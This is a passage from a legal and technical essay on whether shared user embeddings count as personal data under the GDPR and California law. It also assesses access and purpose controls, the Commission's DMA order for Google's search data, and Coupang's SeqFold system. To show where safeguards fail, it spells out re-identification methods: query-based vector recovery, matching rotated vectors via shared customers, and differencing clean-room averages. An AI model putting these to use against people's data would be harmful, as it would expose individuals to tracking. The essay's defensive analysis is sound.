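Suppose the shop sends Ana's vector to other organisations. The vector is plainly personal data for the shop, which has a table connecting each pseudonym to a customer account. Deleting that table would change little while the shop keeps its logs and encoder, because it could run Ana's log through the encoder again and look for the row with identical numbers. The vector is also personal data for a vendor that stores or analyses vectors on the shop's behalf, because the EDPB applies the controller's perspective to anyone who works on the controller's instructions.

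A streaming service with its own logs of many of the same people would be able to find Ana's account if it received a hashed email address with the vector. It might also be able to do so with the shop's encoder or a mapping learned from shared customers. Whether it could find her account from the vector alone is unclear, because no published test seems to cover this case.

The legal result may then depend on who has the burden of proof. The board treats a transfer as involving personal data if "it cannot be ruled out" that the recipient can identify people by reasonably likely means. The shop would have to rule this out, and the lack of research makes that difficult. Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court in the SRB case, put the burden on the regulator, which in his view should have shown why the pseudonymisation was inadequate. Under his approach, the lack of research would help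 the shop, and Stalla-Bourdillon criticises his approach for this reason.

Finally, the vector may go to a recipient that has neither logs of these people nor the encoder. For example, a university might receive a single file of vectors without pseudonyms, use it to compare clustering methods, and publish only overall results. If the university works independently of the shop and keeps the file secure, the vectors are probably anonymous for the university. This could change if the university is likely to pass the file to someone with matching logs, or if hackers could realistically obtain both the file and such logs. The shop would still have to tell its customers that the university would receive the vectors, just as the SRB should have told the people who submitted comments that Deloitte would receive them.

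An advertiser that receives the vector when Ana opens a web page may know just as little about her, but it uses the vector to decide whether to show her an advertisement and how much to bid. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which websites tell an advertising company which pages people visit and send a pseudonym derived from each device. The company never learns a name, but it holds personal data because it can tell people apart and treat them differently. On this view, Ana's vector is personal data for the advertiser but may be anonymous for the university, even though neither could name her.

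### The case for each reading

Google (2025) argued for the narrower reading in its comments on the board's earlier draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. It relied on the Advocate General's opinion that a recipient unable to re-identify people isn't processing personal data. Google also pointed out that, under the broader reading, a recipient might have to re-identify data that the sender had pseudonymised to keep it confidential, in order to answer a request from someone who supplies their pseudonym. A company that gains no legal advantage from pseudonymising data before sharing it also has less reason to do it well.

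Stalla-Bourdillon argues for a broader reading because profiling can threaten people's autonomy even if nobody infers who they are, and because a test applied only to the intended recipient leaves out attackers. Before the judgment, she also argued that Deloitte's data should count as personal because of a "feedback loop" in which Deloitte's analysis would help the SRB assess specific, identified people. The same argument would apply to an analytics firm that returned a score for each pseudonym if the shop then used Ana's score to decide what to offer her.

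The judgment settled that the holder's perspective can matter, which Chiara (2025) treats as the central point in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. It didn't settle whether distinguishing someone is enough to identify them. Participants at an event held by the board were still divided on this, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*. Some wanted the board to reconsider the singling-out criterion, while others insisted that any identifier that allows targeted action on individuals is personal data.

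Both sides can cite Recital 26, which gives singling out as an example of the means of identifying a person. This could mean that singling Ana out identifies her, or that it is only a step towards identifying her. The first reading fits *IAB Europe* better and seems more likely to prevail for advertising. For user embeddings, whether singling out is enough matters more than whose means of identification count, because most buyers want to act on individuals and don't need their names. No court seems to have ruled on a user embedding yet.

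### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the narrower approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Under a passage quoted in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of comments from member states, data later transferred to a third party that could identify people by checking it against its own data would become personal only for that third party. This conflicts with the board's view that such a transfer also makes the data indirectly personal for the sender.

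The board and the EDPS opposed the new definition. They wrote in a joint opinion that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. The member states were divided in March 2026. Austria welcomed keeping the old definition, and Sweden wanted to continue discussing a new one.

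According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments agreed their joint position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition. They propose a separate article on pseudonymisation instead. According to an earlier Council of the EU paper, this article would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the board to give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

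Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its position, which it had not done when White wrote on 22 October. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. The existing definition therefore still applies in December 2026, and only Parliament or the negotiators could revive the Commission's version. Even if they did, companies could still argue about whether an advertiser identifies Ana by singling her out.

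### Legal basis, requests and profiling

If the vector is personal data, the shop needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to compute, store or share it. Anonymising the data also requires a legal basis, since the process starts with personal data. Stricter rules apply if the vector reveals health, political opinions or other sensitive matters, which it may do even if nobody intended it to.

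Ana can ask for a copy of her data and, in many circumstances, for its erasure. The GDPR requires companies to communicate intelligibly, and a list of 256 numbers would tell her very little, so the shop would probably have to explain what it uses the vector for and what it infers from it. Deleting only the vector won't help for long when the shop recomputes its embeddings every night from stored logs. The shop must normally also tell recipients about the erasure, which could be difficult if it has sent the vector to many advertisers.

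These requests are harder to answer for a company that holds vectors without names. Under Article 11, the company doesn't have to collect extra information just to find Ana's row. If it can show that it can't identify her, she loses most of these rights unless she supplies the missing information. PANELFIT's *Pseudonymization and Art. 11 GDPR* describes the most extreme case, in which the company can't find the matching record even when it knows who is asking.

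Ana might supply her own purchase history for the company to run through the encoder. If the history covers exactly the same period as the vector, the match should be reliable. The grocery experiment suggests that if the history covers another period, the closest match could be wrong about a third of the time, and the company might send her someone else's data.

The GDPR also regulates profiling, which includes automated processing to predict a person's interests or behaviour. Under Article 21, Ana can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit score based mainly on Ana's embedding could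 therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the loan refusal.

### Reusing an advertising embedding for credit or fraud

Purpose limitation allows a new use if Ana consents to it or a law permits it. Otherwise, the new purpose must be compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists the factors a company must consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

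Nearly all of these weigh against reusing the embedding for credit scoring. Choosing an advertisement has little to do with deciding on a loan, and someone looking at cots wouldn't expect the visit to affect her credit. The embedding may show that she has just had a child, and she may be unable to borrow as a result. Pseudonymisation gives her little protection, because the lender has to know whose application it is deciding. Without new consent, this reuse is almost certainly incompatible, and even with consent the lender would have to comply with Article 22.

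Fraud detection is a closer case. The GDPR recognises processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. That supplies a legal basis, but it doesn't automatically make the new purpose compatible with the original one. A shop that uses the embedding to check whether someone has taken over Ana's account is protecting the same customer relationship, and she might reasonably expect it. The argument is much weaker if the shop sells fraud scores to other companies, or if payment details alone would work just as well.

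Purposes must be specific and explicit from the start, so a company can't avoid the problem by giving a vague one such as "personalisation and other services". A bank could tell customers at the outset that one embedding will support marketing, credit decisions and fraud checks. It would then not have to show that the uses are compatible with each other, but it would still need a legal basis for each. This is a practical difficulty for models like Revolut's, because much of their commercial value comes from serving several tasks at once.

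### California and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California's main privacy law covers information that a business could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household. The law expressly includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences or behaviour. An embedding that a business uses to predict what a person will buy seems to fit that description well.

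California law excludes "deidentified" information, which a business can't reasonably use to infer anything about a particular consumer or link to one. According to *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), the business must also take reasonable measures to prevent such links, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions. In Europe, the EDPB accepts such contracts only as a complement to technical measures and doesn't treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a ban by law.

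In July 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* that companies can still use hashed identifiers to track people, and should not claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous. The agency had already brought a case against the online therapy company BetterHelp, partly over hashed email addresses that Facebook could match to its own users. The staff post is not a binding rule and doesn't discuss embeddings, but its reasoning would probably apply to a company that calls its user embeddings anonymous while its partners use them to recognise the same people.

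## Whether limits on access and purpose hold

A company can also leave Ana's vector unchanged and limit who may use it and for what. These limits reduce accuracy less than adding noise or changing pseudonyms often. But they only restrict people who need permission to get the data, and the shop that computed the vector usually doesn't, because it holds her log, her account and the encoder.

### What each control stops

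| Control | Whom it hinders | Who gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning scores instead of vectors | A partner that wants to compare vectors | A partner that can request many different scores |
| Query limits | An outsider copying data in bulk | Partners that pool their answers |
| A separate encoder or key for each partner | Two partners comparing their files | One partner linking Ana's own sessions |
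| Processing on the device | The company's staff, and intruders on its servers | Anyone who receives what leaves the device |
| Data clean room | A partner that wants individual records | The operator, or a partner that can query overlapping groups |
| Short retention | An intruder who arrives later | Anyone who has already made a copy |
| Logging | An employee who fears discovery | Someone whose queries look like normal work |
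| Contract that forbids matching | A partner with something to lose | A thief, who has signed nothing |

Only processing on the device reduces the data that the shop itself receives. Ana's phone could compute the vector from her clicks and choose the recommendations locally, though the shop would still know what she bought. Any data that leaves the phone may also be used to re-identify her, as tests of the Topics API showed.

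Returning scores works well if the shop decides what to reveal. If it has a million customers and tells a partner only which of ten risk bands each one is in, the counting bound described earlier limits re-identification to 0.001%. But six such scores have a million possible combinations, so the bound no longer limits re-identification.

If the partner chooses the questions, it may be able to recover the vector. For example, it might submit a vector **w** and receive its product with Ana's vector **u**:

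**w** · **u** = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₂₅₆u₂₅₆

Each answer is one equation with 256 unknowns, so 256 well-chosen questions are enough to recover all of **u**. A daily limit only delays the attack, so a query limit has to count every question ever asked about Ana, from all partners together.

To stop partners from comparing files, the shop could rotate its vectors differently for each partner and keep the rotations secret, like keys. Each partner can still compare customers with each other, because rotation preserves similarities. If the two rotations are **Q**₁ and **Q**₂, Ana's vectors are **a** = **Q**₁**u** and **b** = **Q**₂**u**, and so:

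**b** = **Q**₂**Q**₁ᵀ**a**

The same matrix connects the two copies for every customer. Two partners that can identify 256 shared customers, perhaps from hashed email addresses, could normally calculate the matrix exactly and use it to match everyone else who is in both files. Separate encoders are safer because no exact matrix connects their outputs, but the shop has to train and maintain each one. With either method, a partner that receives Ana's vectors for March and April can still compare them.

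A data clean room is a shared system in which companies combine their data but receive only aggregates. A minimum group size is not enough to protect Ana there. If a partner gets the average vector of 1,000 customers, and then the average for the same group without her, it can subtract:

**u** = 1,000 × (average with Ana) − 999 × (average without Ana)

It helps if the clean room rounds averages to two decimal places, because each number a partner recovers from a pair of overlapping queries can then be off by about 10, while a typical number in a vector of length 1 is about 0.06. A partner with thousands of such pairs could average away much of the error, so the clean room also needs to restrict overlapping queries or add noise under a fixed total epsilon.

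Retention limits and access logs help mainly after something has gone wrong. Deleting old vectors leaves an intruder less to steal, but data a few weeks old probably identifies people nearly as well as new data, judging by the location attack described earlier. An access log shows who read a vector but often not why. Recommending products routinely involves searching for the customers most similar to Ana, and someone could use the same search to link her sessions.

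### The order to share Google's search data

The EU has combined many of these controls in one case involving search logs rather than embeddings. Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google must anonymise the searchers' personal data.

Google's own version, available since 2024, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. This removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, an account of the European Commission's reasoning. Only one company took a licence. The Commission proposed its own rules in April 2026 and adopted the final ones on 16 July. Providers of AI chatbots that search the web can also apply for the data.

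The safeguards that the Commission calls technical change the data before Google shares it:

1. Google removes account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and the time of day. It also breaks up each person's search history, so that recipients see separate queries.
2. It deletes queries containing any name, address, number or single word that 50 or fewer signed-in users have searched for in 13 months. It also deletes unusually long queries.
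3. It groups each day's queries by language, region and type of device. If a group has fewer than 1,000 signed-in users, Google replaces the region with the country, and deletes the queries if the group is still too small.
4. It reconnects up to three successive queries when a user was clearly refining the same search.

According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

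The contractual safeguards require the recipient to keep the data in a segregated computing environment, where nobody can combine it with other datasets. The recipient may not link records to other data or try to re-identify users, including by behavioural fingerprinting. It may use the data only to improve its search service, not for advertising, consumer profiling or training general-purpose AI models.

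The recipient must also log all access, delete the data after 13 months, and check that any model it trains on the data doesn't reproduce it in a way that could expose users. An independent auditor has to approve the arrangements before the recipient gets any data, and then check them within six months and every year after that.

### How much risk the technical measures leave

The technical measures have to prevent three things: finding a chosen person's searches with significant probability, naming the person behind a search picked at random with significant probability, and re-identifying many people by fairly simple methods. The Commission doesn't claim that these measures remove all risk, and contracts and audits are supposed to make the remaining risk insignificant.

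Ted, a privacy expert the Commission paid to help design the measures, explains in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that a formal guarantee against every attacker would have made the data much less useful. The measures are meant to protect against realistic attackers, such as a curious employee or an analytics team that ignores the contract.

The Commission's outside experts tested whether someone could work out which queries came from the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, the chance of correctly grouping queries on similar topics was as low as 10%, and for unrelated queries it was close to that of guessing. For very similar queries, it was about 50% even in groups of 5,000. Connecting unrelated queries matters most because it builds up a profile. Google objected that the tests focused on English and on queries made on the same day.

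These experiments may also underestimate what a recipient that breaks its contract could do. PPC Land describes one experiment in which a language model proposed groups of queries, and a second experiment that measured success by how similar the queries were. A rival search engine could train an encoder on its own users' histories to recognise queries from the same person, much as the smart-meter researchers did with households. This would be much harder with the search data, which lacks exact times and long histories, but it seems worth testing.

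Google told journalists that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the April draft. The Commission replied that Google's testing had lasted at least two months, involved 10 to 15 engineers, and produced only hand-picked worst cases. This is a good answer to the suggestion that anyone could re-identify most users, but the few people in those worst cases would still depend on the contract for protection.

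Google's objections to relying on contracts are harder to dismiss. It pointed out that recipients are search engines that share many of its users, and that neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect re-identification on a recipient's own computers. The segregated environment and the audits partly answer this, since they make matching difficult as well as forbidden. But an auditor who confirms that the barriers exist could still miss an employee who copies a few hundred records by hand.

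### The board's letter and its critics

On 5 May, Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, sent the Commission the board's comments on the April draft. The board accepted that only the searchers' data has to be anonymous. If someone searches for Ana by name, the query may still contain her personal data, which the GDPR continues to cover.

The board also accepted contractual measures, but only to reduce the risk that remains after changes to the data. Those changes must provide robust protection by themselves. The contractual measures count in this case because a binding legal act requires them. The board called its comments "highly contextual", warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere, and stressed that it was not giving the proposals a general endorsement.

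The final order is stricter than the draft. The Commission raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000 and added the segregated environment. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, compares the order with the board's requests. The order removes timestamps and limits the data to three device types, as the board had asked. The board had also suggested adding noise to click data, which it called "highly unique", but published accounts of the order don't mention this.

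Peter Craddock, the lawyer in Rijo's title, argues that the board is more lenient with the Commission than with the organisations that its July draft, Guidelines 02/2026, addresses. He questions whose data Google has to anonymise and which measures are enough to make data anonymous.

The July draft and the Commission's test both allow contracts as a supplement to technical measures, so they conflict less on this point than they appear to. They are harder to reconcile on unusual cases. The July draft requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, whereas the Commission's test allows a few re-identifiable records as long as contracts and audits protect them. The two positions are compatible only if those contracts and audits also make the risk insignificant for the people in those records, which nobody has shown yet.

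Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* welcomes the changes but doubts whether the order meets the GDPR standard, noting that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the policy think tank CIPL, complains that the EU is settling the meaning of anonymisation in three separate workstreams that are "not always in step".

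Google appealed in September 2026, objecting that it would have to share search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google has a commercial interest in sharing less, so its claims should be checked, but they may still be right. Google has until January 2027 to set final prices, so the contracts have not yet been tested in practice.

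### What carries over to embeddings

Little of the technical protection would work for user embeddings. Ted considers removing identifiers the most important step, because it stops recipients from combining a person's queries into a profile. An encoder instead condenses a person's whole history into one vector. A company also can't delete rare words from a finished vector, and hardly any two customers, let alone 1,000, share the same 256 numbers.

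The contractual safeguards are easier to copy, but a company that copied only those would rely on them for nearly all the protection. According to the board's letter, measures that don't alter the data can't make the risk of identification insignificant on their own. So a company that shares ordinary user embeddings under a strict contract is probably still sharing personal data.

The segregated environment, probably the strongest of the contractual safeguards, also conflicts with how companies use embeddings. A search engine can improve its rankings without knowing who made each query, but an advertiser that wants to use Ana's vector has to connect it to her current visit, and a lender has to connect it to her application. In an environment that prevents those connections, the advertiser and lender could train models or study groups of customers but couldn't make decisions about her.

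### One embedding for many purposes

Purpose limits are easier to enforce when each purpose needs different data. If a shop's credit team wants to see what Ana buys, someone has to give it access to her purchases. A general embedding can remove that check, because a team that already has her embedding can use it for another purpose without getting more data about her.

The online retailer Coupang has a system that makes this kind of reuse easy. *SeqFold* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system compresses up to 2,000 of a customer's actions into 2,048 bytes of codes. Each team that receives the codes trains its own decoder to turn them into a vector suited to the team's task. The same codes improved the main measures for search and for query autocomplete by about 0.6% each.

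A team with permission to use such codes for search could train another decoder to predict pregnancy or missed loan payments, if it had labelled examples. The access log would look no different, because the team would be reading the same 2,048 bytes. SeqFold can also export a customer's codes as they stood at any past moment. Engineers need this to keep information from the future out of training data, but it would also let someone trying to link records combine many vectors for each person.

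The purpose an output is used for can also change gradually. Suppose the search team calculates a "new parent" score to rank cots, the advertising team uses the score to define an audience, and a lender later buys access to that audience. Ana's search for a cot then affects her credit, even though each manager may have approved only a small, reasonable step.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that exported codes "can still encode sensitive behavioral signals". They advise companies to follow their existing privacy, retention and access policies for user representations, and say SeqFold doesn't replace auditing and governance. The advice is sensible but leaves the details to whoever deploys the system. The paper doesn't describe Coupang's own policies or report any test of linking.

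### What enforcement would need

To enforce purpose limits, a company first needs a register of every use of an embedding. Each entry should list the encoder version, the logs it was trained on, the team, the task, the recipients and the deletion date. The register also has to cover scores and vectors that teams derive from the embedding, or it would miss how data about Ana's cot could affect her credit.

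New uses need approval, and the best time to require it is probably when a team wants to train a new decoder or classifier, because the new purpose starts then. The company could keep the shared vectors in an isolated environment and release only the results of approved models. The search team would then receive rankings and never handle Ana's vector. Teams would lose some freedom to experiment, which is part of the appeal of a shared embedding.

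Before releasing vectors to another team or a partner, the company should test whether the recipient could link them. The test should use data from two separate periods and people who weren't in the encoder's training data. The attacker in the test should be able to pool several vectors, decline to guess, and use any other data the recipient is likely to hold.

The number of people in the test determines how much a good result proves. If the attack links none of N randomly chosen people, the company can be 95% confident that the attack's true success rate is below about 3/N. To show that the attack links fewer than one person in 1,000, the company would need to test about 3,000 people with no successes. If the attack succeeds once, the company would need to test about 4,700 people. Even then, the result covers only that attack and the average customer, so the company should test people with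 unusual habits separately.

The Commission plans to review the Google order every two years and can reopen it sooner if new evidence, such as a better attack, materially changes the facts. A company that retrains its encoder every few months would have to test more often, because each new encoder needs a new test.

These limits still depend on the company that holds all the data, because it writes the register, approves the uses and chooses the test. The Google order requires outside auditors for the recipients, but it doesn't limit what Google does with its own full logs. The GDPR requires most companies to keep a record of their processing purposes and show it to the regulator on request. If the shop's record lists only "personalisation", the regulator will learn very little from it about what the shop does with Ana's vector.
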